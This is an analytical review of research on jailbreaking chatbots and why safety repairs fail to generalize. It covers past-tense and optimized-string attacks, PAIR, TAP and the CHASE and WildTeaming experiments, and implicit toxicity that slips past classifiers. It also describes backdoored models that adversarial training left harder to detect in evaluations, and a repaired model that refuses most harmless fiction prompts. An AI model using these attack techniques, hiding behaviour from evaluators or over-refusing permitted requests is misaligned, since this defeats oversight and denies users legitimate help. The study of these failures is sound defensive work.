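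In the same study, optimized strings that other researchers had created on the Vicuna model succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. According to the same judge, putting requests in the past tense worked 47% of the time on the older model and 65% on the newer one. OpenAI had evidently made GPT-4o much more resistant to the strings, perhaps by training against them, but no more resistant to a change of tense.

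Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested the R2D2 model. Plain requests succeeded on 23% of the test set and past-tense requests on 98%, the highest past-tense rate among the eight main models. Intensive training against one attack had left a very simple one almost fully effective. The study didn't include Zephyr, so it can't show whether R2D2's training reduced or increased the weakness.

### Safety in the opening words

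The third proposed cause lies in the reply. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens. If x is a request and h a harmful reply, then

Pr(h | x) = Pr(first token of h | x) × Pr(rest of h | x, first token of h)

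Training can reduce this product to zero by bringing the first factor to zero and leaving the second at 1. The model then looks perfectly safe until an attack gets its reply started.

Several observations support this account. Llama 2 7B Chat opened with one of two stock phrases in 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests. The version without safety training gave harmful replies 68.6% of the time, but starting its reply with a refusal phrase cut that rate to as low as 2.1%. The probabilities the two versions gave to the tokens of a harmful reply differed much more for the first few tokens than for later ones. When given the first five tokens of a harmful reply, the safety-trained model went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time.

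Qi and colleagues attribute this to how models are trained. People who write example replies for training don't begin with dangerous instructions and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so there are almost no harmful continuations to penalize.

To test the explanation, the researchers fine-tuned the Llama model on 256 harmful requests, half the time with a reply that begins harmfully and then switches to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve its other behaviour. The success rate of attacks that supply the first five tokens of the reply fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. Although the fine-tuning used no optimized strings, GCG's success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on one set of requests and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another. The success rate of attacks that vary how randomly the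 model picks its words fell from 54.9% to 11.3% on the first set. The model's usefulness on ordinary tasks hardly changed.

This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and three kinds of attack became weaker. But the main comparison is with the original model, so some of the gain may come from extra training in refusing. All three attacks also work by getting the model past the opening words of its reply, where it would normally refuse. GCG, for example, searches for strings that make an agreeable first phrase more likely. An attack that makes the request look innocent may work differently, since nothing would then prompt the model to refuse at any point in its reply.

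Later work suggests that the shallowness comes from training methods and that models don't use all the information they have about harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful replies and read the model's activations there. The activations separated harmful from harmless text more clearly the longer the reply had run, so the model had information about the harm even while it continued to write. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard training on pairs of good and bad replies with training in planned stages. Averaged over three models, staged training suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100 of the reply. The models also resisted supplied openings better, as the explanation predicts.

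Shallow safety explains why a chatbot that doesn't refuse at once often complies in full, but not why a repair against role-play attacks fails to make it refuse persuasion attacks. That depends on which inputs the model has learned to refuse, so surface marks and missing coverage are still needed to explain why a repair overfits to one attack style.

### Changing only the training attacks

To show that the training attacks themselves limit a repair, an experiment has to vary them and keep everything else the same. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For one version of the repair, they used reinforcement learning to train a second language model to reword harmful requests, without showing it any known jailbreaks. Its reward was

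reward = bypass × intent

Bypass is zero if the target refuses, and otherwise rises with how specific and convincing the reply is. Intent measures how far the reply fulfils the original request. Because the reward is the product of these two scores, the attacker gains nothing by turning the request into a harmless one that the target will answer. For the comparison version, the researchers replaced this attacker's attacks with ones collected from PAIR.

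Both versions went through the same two training stages. In the first, reinforcement learning rewarded the chatbot for refusing attacks, which raised the CHASE version's refusal rate on the training attacks from 0% to 48%. In the second, the researchers sampled many replies from the partly repaired model and fine-tuned it on the best refusals, along with harmless prompts and helpful answers.

They tested the results with five attack families on 100 requests from each of two collections, BeaverTails and JailbreakBench. A judge scored each reply by

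harm = (1 − r) × (c + s − 2) / 8

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and c and s rate how convincing and how specific the reply is, from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0 and the most harmful possible reply scores 1. The table gives the average scores.

| Attack | Requests | Original model | Trained on PAIR | Trained on CHASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | BeaverTails | 0.629 | 0.080 | 0.451 |
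| PAIR | JailbreakBench | 0.705 | 0.195 | 0.565 |
| TAP | BeaverTails | 0.575 | 0.522 | 0.310 |
| TAP | JailbreakBench | 0.501 | 0.434 | 0.229 |
| AutoDAN | BeaverTails | 0.618 | 0.539 | 0.304 |
| AutoDAN | JailbreakBench | 0.509 | 0.375 | 0.128 |
| PAP | BeaverTails | 0.472 | 0.477 | 0.241 |
| PAP | JailbreakBench | 0.646 | 0.593 | 0.298 |
| Translation | BeaverTails | 0.091 | 0.081 | 0.079 |
| Translation | JailbreakBench | 0.040 | 0.124 | 0.115 |

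Over all ten rows, CHASE training cut the mean harm score by 43.2% and PAIR training cut it by 28.6%. These averages understate how much better CHASE training generalizes, because they include PAIR attacks, which only the PAIR-trained model had trained on. More than three quarters of that model's total improvement came on PAIR itself. On the other four families, which neither model had trained on, CHASE training cut the mean harm score by 50.6% and PAIR training by 8.9%.

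Training on PAIR attacks worked very well against PAIR and hardly at all against the other families. Markasserithodi and colleagues write that the PAIR-trained model "collapses on mechanistically distinct families", which is too strong if it suggests that the model became worse than it had been. On TAP, AutoDAN and PAP, its scores range from about 1% higher than the original model's to 26% lower. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since each row covers only 100 requests and an average can easily move by 0.05. The TAP results are the most striking because TAP is closely related to PAIR. Both use a second model to reword a request in response to the target's replies, so a repair can evidently be tied to something narrower than a general method of attack.

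The JailbreakBench scores, which make up half of the table, may be too good because some requests may have appeared in both training and testing. According to the paper's description of its data, the training requests came from BeaverTails, but its list of training settings also includes JailbreakBench, which supplied 100 of the test requests. The main finding still holds on the BeaverTails requests alone. With PAIR left out, the reductions there are 7.8% for PAIR training and 46.8% for CHASE training.

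The translation rows show that both repairs could also do harm. On JailbreakBench, the score roughly tripled from a very low starting point, and the CHASE-trained model's refusal rate fell from 92% to 77%. Because the score rose about as much after both kinds of training, the choice of attacks probably didn't cause the rise. Markasserithodi and colleagues attribute it to a slight weakening of safety in other languages during fine-tuning. On BeaverTails, the CHASE-trained model refused more translated requests than before, so the effect isn't consistent.

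CHASE training did not make the model refuse PAIR attacks more often. On JailbreakBench, the repaired model refused 11% of the time, the same rate as the original. Its harm score fell only because its replies were less convincing and specific, which may partly reflect a general loss of ability. Yet when the researchers replayed published PAIR attacks from JailbreakBench, none succeeded. The replay made the model look immune to PAIR, even though it still rarely refused when PAIR could adapt to its refusals.

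### Whether refusing fiction explains the gain

The CHASE-trained model refused none of 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, which had also supplied harmless examples for its training. But on XSTest, whose safe prompts resemble harmful ones, it refused 99.0% of the harmful prompts and answered only 44.4% of the 250 safe ones. Markasserithodi and colleagues describe this level of refusal as elevated, though they give no XSTest figure for the original model. The model's MT-Bench score also fell from 7.42 to 5.50, with the largest losses in mathematics, science and the humanities.

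Among the safe prompts in XSTest, the chatbot answered 96% of questions about public figures' privacy, 76% of those asking for definitions and 68% of those about historical events. It answered only 24% of prompts with figurative language, 16% of questions about fictional characters' privacy and 8% of prompts set in a safe context such as a game or story. This is what one would expect if the chatbot had learned to treat fiction as a sign of an attack. The attacking model had often settled on fictional and role-play framings, and nothing in the fine-tuning specifically taught the chatbot that such framings can be innocent.

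Some of the protection against unseen families therefore probably comes from refusing fiction. Attackers use pretence so often that a chatbot that avoided it would resist many methods that otherwise work quite differently. Markasserithodi and colleagues say this too, and present the over-refusal as a tradeoff for the protection. They also concede that the model "classifies by framing features rather than user intent". They attribute the transfer to the attacking model discovering basic elements that many attack families share. That may be true, but if one of those elements is simply a fictional setting, the repaired model has learned a more common surface feature and still hasn't learned to recognize the harm.

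Refusing fiction can't explain the whole improvement. The model doesn't refuse every pretence, since hand-written role-play attacks still succeeded 27.8% of the time in a separate test. It also did much better than the original against persuasion, which doesn't always involve a story. The paper reports XSTest and MT-Bench results only for the CHASE-trained model, so it is unknown how much of the gain would remain without the extra refusals. If the PAIR-trained model refused far fewer safe prompts, the two repairs would differ in how cautious they make the model as well as in how well they generalize to other attacks.

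The experiment shows that the choice of training attacks can determine whether a repair works against other attack families, but not which property of the attacks matters. CHASE's attacks may have been more varied than PAIR's, or they may have had more in common with the test attacks. The researchers ran two more rounds of attack and repair with CHASE, and the mean harm score fell from 0.272 after the first round to 0.162 and then 0.115. The XSTest and MT-Bench results come from the first round, so the later rounds may have had larger side effects than those results show.

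### When training sharpens a hidden trigger

Adversarial training can also teach a model to distinguish attacks that researchers have found from inputs that still make it fail. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built language models with a backdoor, a planted behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears in the input. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that this behaviour could survive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at recognizing the trigger. The bad behaviour then became harder to find, and the models appeared safe in evaluations.

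The min-max objective allows this outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves every time it meets the trigger and 30% of the time on inputs that resemble it. Red-teamers who don't know the trigger find only the lookalikes, and the developer trains the model to behave well on those. The model can either lose the behaviour altogether or learn to misbehave only on the exact trigger. Either way, the failure rate drops to zero on the attacks the red-teamers found and on held-out attacks of the same kind. The failure rate on the trigger itself also drops to zero if the model has lost the behaviour, but stays at 100% if it hasn't.

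Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors deliberately, so their result shows that adversarial training can leave a backdoor in place, but not how often ordinary repairs leave weaknesses behind. A chatbot's usual weaknesses have no secret trigger, and an attacker can find them by trying other styles. But a developer who sees failures on known attacks fall to zero still can't tell whether the repair fixed the underlying weakness or only stopped that style of attack. Testing more attacks from the same search won't settle this.

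## Whether repairs reach implicit and coded toxicity

A repair can also leave a weakness in place because the judge never counted the harmful replies as failures. This is a particular problem with implicit toxicity, where the harm lies in what a reply implies. Suppose a user mentions that their sister has failed another driving test, and the chatbot answers, "Well, she is your sister." The reply is an insult only because of what the user said before it. A reply can also present a stereotype as a compliment, as in "It's lovely that she became an engineer, when most women prefer working with people." Other insults use words whose offensive meaning only some readers know. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", which means ham but has become a political insult. Lists of banned words don't solve the problem, because a chatbot can still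 produce an unsafe reply "composed entirely of safe words" (Xu and colleagues, 2020).

### How the judge limits the repair

The developer trains the model only on replies that the judge flagged, so harmful replies that the judge passed add nothing to the repair. Some may enter the training data as examples of good behaviour. If the developer then tests the repaired model with the same judge, the test misses the same kinds of failure as the search did.

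To see how much this can matter, suppose a chatbot produces 100 failures, 70 explicit and 30 implicit. The judge catches 95% of the explicit ones and 40% of the implicit ones. The repair removes 90% of the kinds of failure the judge flagged and has no effect on the rest.

| | Explicit | Implicit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures before the repair | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Flagged, so used in training | 66.5 | 12 | 78.5 |
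| Not flagged | 3.5 | 18 | 21.5 |
| Flagged by the judge in the retest | 6.65 | 1.2 | 7.85 |
| Failures that really remain | 10.15 | 19.2 | 29.35 |

In the retest, reported failures fell by 90%, from 78.5 to 7.85, but actual failures fell by about 71%. The share of failures that were implicit rose from 30% before the repair to 65% afterwards.

Now suppose the repair generalized perfectly and also removed 90% of the failures the judge had missed. Only 10 failures would remain, 7 explicit and 3 implicit. The judge would flag 95% of the 7 and 40% of the 3, which again comes to 7.85. The retest therefore gives the same result whether or not the repair reached implicit toxicity.

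Correcting for the judge's known error rate doesn't help if the developer measured that rate before the repair. The judge caught 78.5% of all failures on the old model but catches only 27% on the repaired one, because the repair removed most of the failures it could recognize. To find the failures it misses, the developer needs people, or a judge with different weaknesses, to read the replies it passed.

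### Two collections of implicit hate

Most earlier datasets came from searches for slurs and other offensive words, so researchers first had to collect examples of implicit hate. For *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) gathered tweets that American hate groups had posted between 2015 and 2017 and filtered out those with openly offensive language. Crowdworkers labelled 4,909 of the remaining tweets as implicit hate and 933 as explicit hate. The researchers sorted the implicit tweets into six main categories, including irony, stereotypes, incitement and claims that the majority group is the real victim.

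Perspective, a Google service that scores text for toxicity, reached an F1 of 55.2 at separating implicit hate from harmless tweets. The best classifier trained on the new collection reached 70.4. It missed 5.5% of the implicit threats but 36.3% of the incitement, which often praised the writer's own group.

ElSherief and colleagues then examined 100 of the tweets that this classifier had missed. Coded symbols appeared in 15% of them. More often, the classifier missed how a tweet presented a group (25%) or an implied link between two statements (19%), as when a writer says they like someone and adds that the person is white. Training the classifier on every known code word would therefore fix only a small share of these errors.

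*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 to produce examples on a much larger scale. The dataset has 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, about half toxic and half harmless, and 98.2% of all the statements contain no profanity or slurs. The researchers fine-tuned two existing classifiers on the dataset and measured their AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5.

| Test set | HateBERT before | HateBERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
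|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen's own test | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Social Bias Frames, written by people | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Latent Hatred, written by people | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| DynaHate, written by people to fool a classifier | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

The training helped on every test, but the gains were smaller on human-written text (0.05 to 0.19) than on statements from the same generator (0.36 to 0.39).

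Hartvigsen and colleagues also tried making the generator favour wording that a classifier would misjudge. This raised the share of statements that HateBERT misclassified from 16.8% to 26.4%. But people found only 40.3% of the statements meant to be toxic actually toxic, down from 67.7% without this method. GPT-3's paraphrases in the study by Ziegler and colleagues had the same fault.

### Replies that classifiers could not recognize

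Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, studied chatbot replies instead of isolated statements. They had GPT-3.5 answer provocative messages from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data with toxic replies that contained no openly toxic words. Of the replies that people labelled toxic, five classifiers missed between 58.5% (a prompted language model) and 96.7% (both Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service). The researchers then used reinforcement learning to make a Llama model produce replies that were harder to detect, and the miss rates rose to between 62.9% and 99.6%.

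Retraining a classifier on such replies helped a great deal. The researchers took a classifier trained on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data and added 2,000 toxic replies from GPT-3.5 and 2,000 from the tuned Llama model, all labelled by people, to its training data. The table shows the percentage of toxic replies each version caught.

| Training data | Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | GPT-3.5 replies | Tuned Llama replies |
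|---|---|---|---|
| Bot-Adversarial Dialogue only | 75.2 | 35.9 | 9.8 |
| With GPT-3.5 replies added | 76.3 | 80.1 | 71.6 |
| With both kinds of reply added | 78.2 | 82.3 | 78.7 |

The 71.6% is the most encouraging figure, because that classifier had seen no replies from the tuned Llama model. But the Llama model had learned from GPT-3.5's replies before the reinforcement learning began, so the two generators are related. The starting figure of 9.8% also exaggerates the improvement, because the reinforcement learning had rewarded replies that got past a classifier trained on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data. Nobody ran a new search for toxic replies that get past the retrained classifiers, and the comparison covers only toxic replies, so it doesn't show how many more harmless replies those classifiers would flag.

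In the same study, Wen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 label replies as implicitly toxic, explicitly toxic or harmless to train their attacking model. GPT-3.5 had caught only 68.8% of its own toxic replies in an earlier test. The researchers read the replies it had labeled harmless and found that nearly 30% were implicitly toxic. A developer who used those labels for a repair would teach the chatbot that such replies are acceptable.

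One of their side experiments comes close to a repair. They took a Llama model that had learned to write implicitly toxic replies and trained it with a reward that mainly penalized replies one classifier considered toxic. People judged 54.0% of its replies toxic before this training and 20.9% afterwards, but the average share of toxic replies that the five classifiers missed rose from 76.7% to 86.3%. These figures imply that the toxic replies an average classifier could detect fell from 12.6% to 2.9% of all replies, a drop of 77%, while those it couldn't detect fell from 41.4% to 18.0%, a drop of 56%. Unlike the repair in the invented example, the training therefore reduced toxicity that classifiers miss, but by less than the drop in detected toxicity would suggest. It also left the model with about six undetected toxic replies for every detected one, up from about three.

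### Repairs that carry over and repairs that do not

*IF-GUIDE* (2025), a more recent paper, also suggests that some protection carries over. It compares ways to make Pythia-1B, a small language model, less toxic. Its usual classifier had learned mostly from explicit examples, so the paper also reports an implicit toxicity score from a classifier trained on ToxiGen. Filtering toxic text out of the training data lowered that score from 0.548 to about 0.40, and training on pairs of good and bad replies lowered it by about as much. The paper's own method, which traces toxic output back to the training text that contributed to it, lowered the score to 0.245. However, in the study by Wen and colleagues, a classifier of the same kind missed 75% of GPT-3.5's toxic replies, so the remaining toxicity may be considerably higher than the score indicates.

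Studies of social bias have less hopeful results. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after the training that makes it a safe assistant. When they asked directly whether the model agreed with a racial stereotype, it gave biased answers 49.6% of the time before the training and 8.1% after. They also asked it to pair the words "black" and "white" with other words, such as "wallet" and "revolver". An unbiased model would pair "black" with the negative word half the time. The original model did so 64.1% of the time and the safety-trained model 91.4%.

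The increase may have occurred because the model had learned to be careful about race but didn't always detect when race was the subject, rather than because safety training made it more racist. Sun and colleagues found that the trained model tended to treat "black" and "white" as colours, and gave nearly the same answers when told explicitly that they were colours. When they used names associated with Black and white Americans instead, the biased share was 38.5%, below the level of chance. So safety training did affect the indirect task when the reference to race was clearer. In a smaller Llama model, replacing the internal activations for the two words with ones that referred to race cut the biased share from 97.3% to 71.2%, which also supports this explanation.

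*Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports that as two small Llama 3.2 models received more safety training, their explicit bias fell to near zero while their implicit bias stayed about the same.

Newer models are still more lenient with positive stereotypes than with negative ones. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, asked seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to complete sentences with the name of a group. On race, the models refused 13.6% of the sentences with a negative description and 3.4% of those with a positive one. When the models did answer direct questions about which group should get a job or resource, they chose the stereotyped answer 98% of the time. This fits poorly with the paper's broader claim that models resist stereotypes when asked directly and repeat them when asked indirectly.

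### Whether stronger judges close the gap

In the invented example, raising the judge's catch rate for implicit failures from 40% to 80% would cut the failures left after the repair from about 29 to about 19. Developers may have much better judges now than they had in 2021, but the commercial services that many of them rely on were still much weaker on implicit hate when *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them in 2024. The table gives the percentage of hateful or toxic texts that each service missed in two mostly implicit collections and two mostly explicit ones.

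| Service | ToxiGen (implicit) | Social Bias Frames (implicit) | Civil Comments (explicit) | HateXplain (explicit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 51.9 | 25.1 | 8.1 | 20.0 |
| Google | 35.5 | 22.4 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| Microsoft | 63.9 | 42.0 | 28.1 | 10.3 |
| OpenAI | 33.2 | 53.4 | 25.6 | 8.9 |
| Perspective | 75.4 | 55.0 | 20.9 | 20.6 |

Part of the problem is the threshold at which a service labels text toxic. Perspective missed three quarters of the toxic ToxiGen statements but wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. Its AUC was 0.83, so it usually scored toxic statements higher than harmless ones, but often not high enough to reach the threshold. A developer could catch more of them by lowering the threshold, but this could cause many more false alarms. Google's service has low miss rates in the table, but it wrongly flagged between 39% and 77% of the harmless texts, depending on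 the collection.

A written policy can help a language model recognize toxicity it would otherwise miss. According to *IYKYK* (2025), which tests whether language models can decode extremist slang, researchers who had earlier studied antisemitic code words got better answers when they defined a coded message in the prompt. Wen and colleagues found that a language model could recognize toxic replies it had previously missed when they added their own written analysis to the prompt. But a person has to find the harm before writing that analysis, and developers want the judge to find it.

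The judge also needs access to the conversation, as did the classifiers that Dinan and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues tested. *ShieldVLM* (2025), which covers text combined with images, found that moderation services and models did worse on implicit than on explicit toxicity. It notes that most of them were not specifically trained to judge whole dialogues.

More elaborate judges do better still. In *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026), a moderating model consults other models that represent the communities a message might target. The system's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful messages caught and the share of harmless messages allowed, was 0.86. Its remaining mistakes included stereotypes that require wider social and political knowledge to understand.

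Even at that accuracy, most of the replies the judge flags can be harmless when failures are rare. Suppose both shares are 86% and 100 of 10,000 replies are implicitly hateful. The judge catches 86 of the 100 but also flags 1,386 of the 9,900 harmless replies, so about 94% of the flagged replies are harmless. A chatbot trained on all of them would mostly learn to avoid harmless replies. People would have to check the flagged replies first, which is slow but much quicker than reading all 10,000.

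### New words and other languages

A judge that works today may also fail as language changes. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models on English-language Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o had the best overall score, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 in the 2017 sample to 0.60 in the 2022 sample. They attribute such declines to changes in language, but much of this one probably comes from a change in the mix of posts. One small model labeled no posts hateful, and its scores imply that hateful posts made up about half of the 2017 sample but only 29% of the 2022 sample. F1 falls when the hateful class becomes rarer, even if a model's error rates stay the same. With its 2017 error rates, GPT-4o would have scored about 0.63 on the 2022 posts.

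Another of their comparisons bears more directly on repairs and doesn't have this problem, because every classifier was tested on the same posts. It compared four versions of a classifier from successive rounds of training on text that people had written to fool it. The first version averaged 0.598 over the six years, and the later ones averaged 0.553, 0.564 and 0.592, so the extra rounds of attack and repair gave no added protection against ordinary hate speech from other years. The later versions also changed their classifications slightly more often than the first when the researchers replaced a word with a newly coined one of the same meaning. GPT-4o changed its classification for 9.4% of sentences, more often than any of the four versions.

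Coded language can't do much harm if nobody understands it. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) found that when the researchers disguised more of the words in misinformation, seven language models detected less of it but also recovered less of its meaning. They didn't test human readers, who may understand their own group's slang much better than a model does. Once a code becomes widely known, detecting it gets easier. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) treats expressions that have become public knowledge as the easy kind of implicit hate, which a simple classifier can handle, and reserves more resource-intensive methods for messages that depend on a particular target or context.

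There is less evidence for languages other than English. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) gave several models a definition and examples of coded language and asked them to find it in Chinese online reviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most but raised more false alarms, while DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best F1. The reviews were coded but not necessarily toxic, so the test measures only whether a model notices coded language. Repairs can also weaken protection in other languages, as CHASE training did for translated requests on one of its two test sets.

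### Disagreement, dialect and mentions of minorities

People often disagree about what is implicitly toxic, which limits how well anyone can train or test a judge. In Latent Hatred, all three crowdworkers chose the same label for only 45.6% of tweets, although at least two agreed on 95.3%. When ElSherief and colleagues asked crowdworkers to sort implicit hate into finer categories, agreement fell below 30%, and the researchers trained three assistants to do it instead. For ToxiGen, all three annotators agreed on 55% of the test statements.

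Suppose that each statement has one correct label out of two options and that three annotators make independent mistakes. If they agree unanimously 55% of the time, each annotator is right about 82% of the time, and the majority is still wrong for about 9% of statements. With labels like these, a tester couldn't tell an excellent judge from a good one. In practice, some statements have no single correct label, because people differ in what offends them. Xu and colleagues allowed for this by asking workers to estimate what share of the population would consider a reply unsafe. Such estimates let a developer decide how much offence to tolerate, a decision that a majority vote hides.

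A stricter judge may also penalize some dialects. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026), 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, judged 20 pairs of messages. Each pair had the same content, once in standard American English and once in African American Vernacular English. Eighteen of the models called the dialect version toxic more often, and the average gap was 9 percentage points. A developer who used such a judge for a repair would train the chatbot to avoid the dialect or treat its speakers with suspicion. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect without a separate judge, because the models that score replies during training often give standard English higher scores, according to evidence cited in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026).

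Törnberg found that all 19 models rated a person with a name associated with Black or Arab people as more hireable than an otherwise identical person with a white-sounding name. When the text was in the dialect and gave no such name, all 19 rated the person as less hireable. Törnberg suggests that training may have corrected the bias that auditors can most easily check without correcting the less obvious one.

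Classifiers can also mistake the mention of a minority for an attack on it. When Hartmann and colleagues gave Google's service 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, half of them harmless, it flagged 385. Hartvigsen and colleagues note that in one earlier dataset, more than 93% of the posts that mentioned Jewish people were toxic, so a classifier could do well there just by flagging every mention. To prevent this, ToxiGen has roughly equal numbers of toxic and harmless statements about each group. A repair needs similarly balanced examples, or the chatbot may learn to avoid talking about the groups it is supposed to protect.

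## What makes a repair cover more kinds of attack

Training a model on harmless examples that resemble attacks reduces over-refusal, and it may also help a repair work against unseen attacks. If harmless and harmful prompts share a style, the model can't use the style to decide what to refuse. Some researchers also include attacks that are as varied as possible in the training data. Others train the model against changes to its internal activations instead of against particular texts, or teach it a written policy to reason from before it answers.

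### Training on more varied attacks

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) collected varied attacks from ordinary users whom nobody had asked to attack a chatbot. The researchers searched two public collections of chatbot conversations for prompts that a moderation service had flagged, and kept about 16,850 that drew harmful replies from a lightly safety-trained model. They identified 35 tactics by hand in some 200 of the prompts, then used GPT-4 to look for those and for new ones in the rest. After merging near-duplicates, they had 5,688 distinct tactics. The prompts averaged 6.3 tactics each, compared with about two in samples from three public sets of safety-training data.

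A language model then rewrote plain harmful requests using two to seven tactics picked at random. The dataset pairs about 262,000 prompts with replies. It includes plain and disguised harmful requests, harmless requests that sound harmful, and harmless requests written like jailbreaks. To see what each kind contributes, the researchers trained versions of Llama 2 7B on 300,000 ordinary examples plus different parts of the dataset. The table gives results as percentages. DAN is a well-known set of human-written jailbreaks collected by other researchers.

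| Safety examples added | Plain harmful requests that succeeded | DAN jailbreaks that succeeded | New WildTeaming attacks that succeeded | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 66.0 | 71.0 | 0.8 |
| Plain, harmful and harmless | 1.9 | 43.7 | 57.5 | 1.2 |
| Jailbreak-style, harmful only | 32.1 | 44.3 | 1.0 | 54.8 |
| Jailbreak-style, harmful and harmless | 20.8 | 16.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
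| All four kinds | 3.1 | 14.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The model trained only on harmful jailbreak-style prompts stopped 99% of new attacks from the same source. But it also refused more than half of the harmless prompts in that style, and 44% of the DAN jailbreaks still worked. A second model, also trained on harmless prompts in the same style, cut the success rate of DAN jailbreaks to 16%. The first model had probably learned to recognize WildTeaming's style, which DAN prompts only partly share, and the harmless prompts probably forced the second to learn to detect harmful content instead. However, the second model presumably also trained on more examples, which could account for part of the difference.

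Training on plain requests gave only weak protection against jailbreaks, and a fifth of plain harmful requests still succeeded after training on jailbreaks. The full mixture did well on everything and did little harm to ordinary use. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 75.9% to 74.6%, while its MT-Bench score rose from 5.84 to 6.29.

The DAN result probably overstates the protection against new styles. Users had widely shared those jailbreaks and pasted them into chatbots, so the conversations the researchers searched probably contained many of the same tactics. The tests also used fixed attacks that did not adapt to the defense.

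Developers can also generate varied attacks without chat logs. Rainbow Teaming (Samvelyan et al., 2024) sorts attacks into a grid by kind of risk and attack style. A language model rewrites an existing attack to fit a chosen cell, and a judge keeps the better of the new attack and the one already there. This prevents one successful trick from filling the whole grid. Samvelyan and colleagues report that fine-tuning on the results made a Llama 2 model safer without hurting its general abilities. But somebody has to choose the styles for the grid, so the method mostly varies attacks within styles that people already know.

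### Variety or quantity

A larger training set usually contains more kinds of attack, so its success doesn't show whether variety or quantity helped. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two. They combined 2,949 harmful requests with about 20 attack styles, then split the resulting prompts so that the training and test sets shared no topics or styles. Training topics included violence and cybercrime, while test topics included illegal weapons, fraud and health. They used direct preference optimization, which takes a good and a bad reply to the same prompt and trains the model to make the good one more likely relative to the bad one. The bad replies were the model's own failures.

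On four Llama and Qwen models, this reduced the success rate of the unseen attacks by 10 to 30 percentage points. Three of the four made most of their gains within the first 2,000 examples. At commercial prices the training would have cost about $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one.

The researchers then varied the number of attack styles in training from 1 to 12 and the number of topics from 1 to 6. More variety sometimes helped a little, but the number of examples mattered more. This goes against Mazeika and colleagues' view that a model may need training on several different attacks to resist unseen ones.

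The experiment could have missed a real effect of variety. The training styles were ready-made templates or automatic rewordings, so a set of twelve may have been less varied than it sounds. Styles from one attack method, ReNeLLM, appeared in both the training and test sets, which made the test easier. The judge agreed with human reviewers on only about 78% of replies, roughly as often as the reviewers agreed with each other, so small differences would have been hard to detect.

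How much data a repair needs also depends on the model's earlier training. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues started with models that already had safety training, while *WildTeaming at Scale* started with a model that had none. That model improved considerably with 2,000 safety examples but needed up to 60,000 to give satisfactory responses more than 95% of the time.

Counting styles may be a poor way to measure variety. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) breaks published attacks down into reusable skills and finds that newer attacks are largely new combinations of skills from older ones. Its repair trains on many combinations of skills instead of on complete attacks. The study reports that this gave better protection against unseen attacks, and that covering more skills helped more than adding data alone. If so, twelve templates that rely on the same few skills would protect little better than one,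 which could explain why Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found so little benefit. It would also fit the CHASE experiment, in which changing only the source of the attacks greatly changed the protection against unseen families. However, training on combinations of known skills would not cover an attack that depended on a new skill.

More data can also make a model refuse too many harmless requests. After about 4,000 examples, the larger Llama model in the study by Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues refused more than 20% of the harmless but toxic-sounding prompts in the OR-Bench test. With 50,000 examples, partly from other datasets, the smaller Llama refused up to 35% of the standard prompts and 70% of the hardest ones. The larger Qwen model's refusal rate stayed stable even at 100,000 examples. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues nevertheless advise against mixing harmless requests into the training data,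 though such requests proved essential in the WildTeaming experiments. The two repairs differ in training method, amount of data and starting model, so a developer would have to test which advice applies to a given chatbot.

### Training against changes to activations

Very different attacks may have similar effects inside a model. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* reports that different attacks work by removing the same feature of the model's activations, one that normally leads to a refusal. If so, a developer could remove that feature during training and teach the model to refuse anyway, without collecting every kind of text that removes it.

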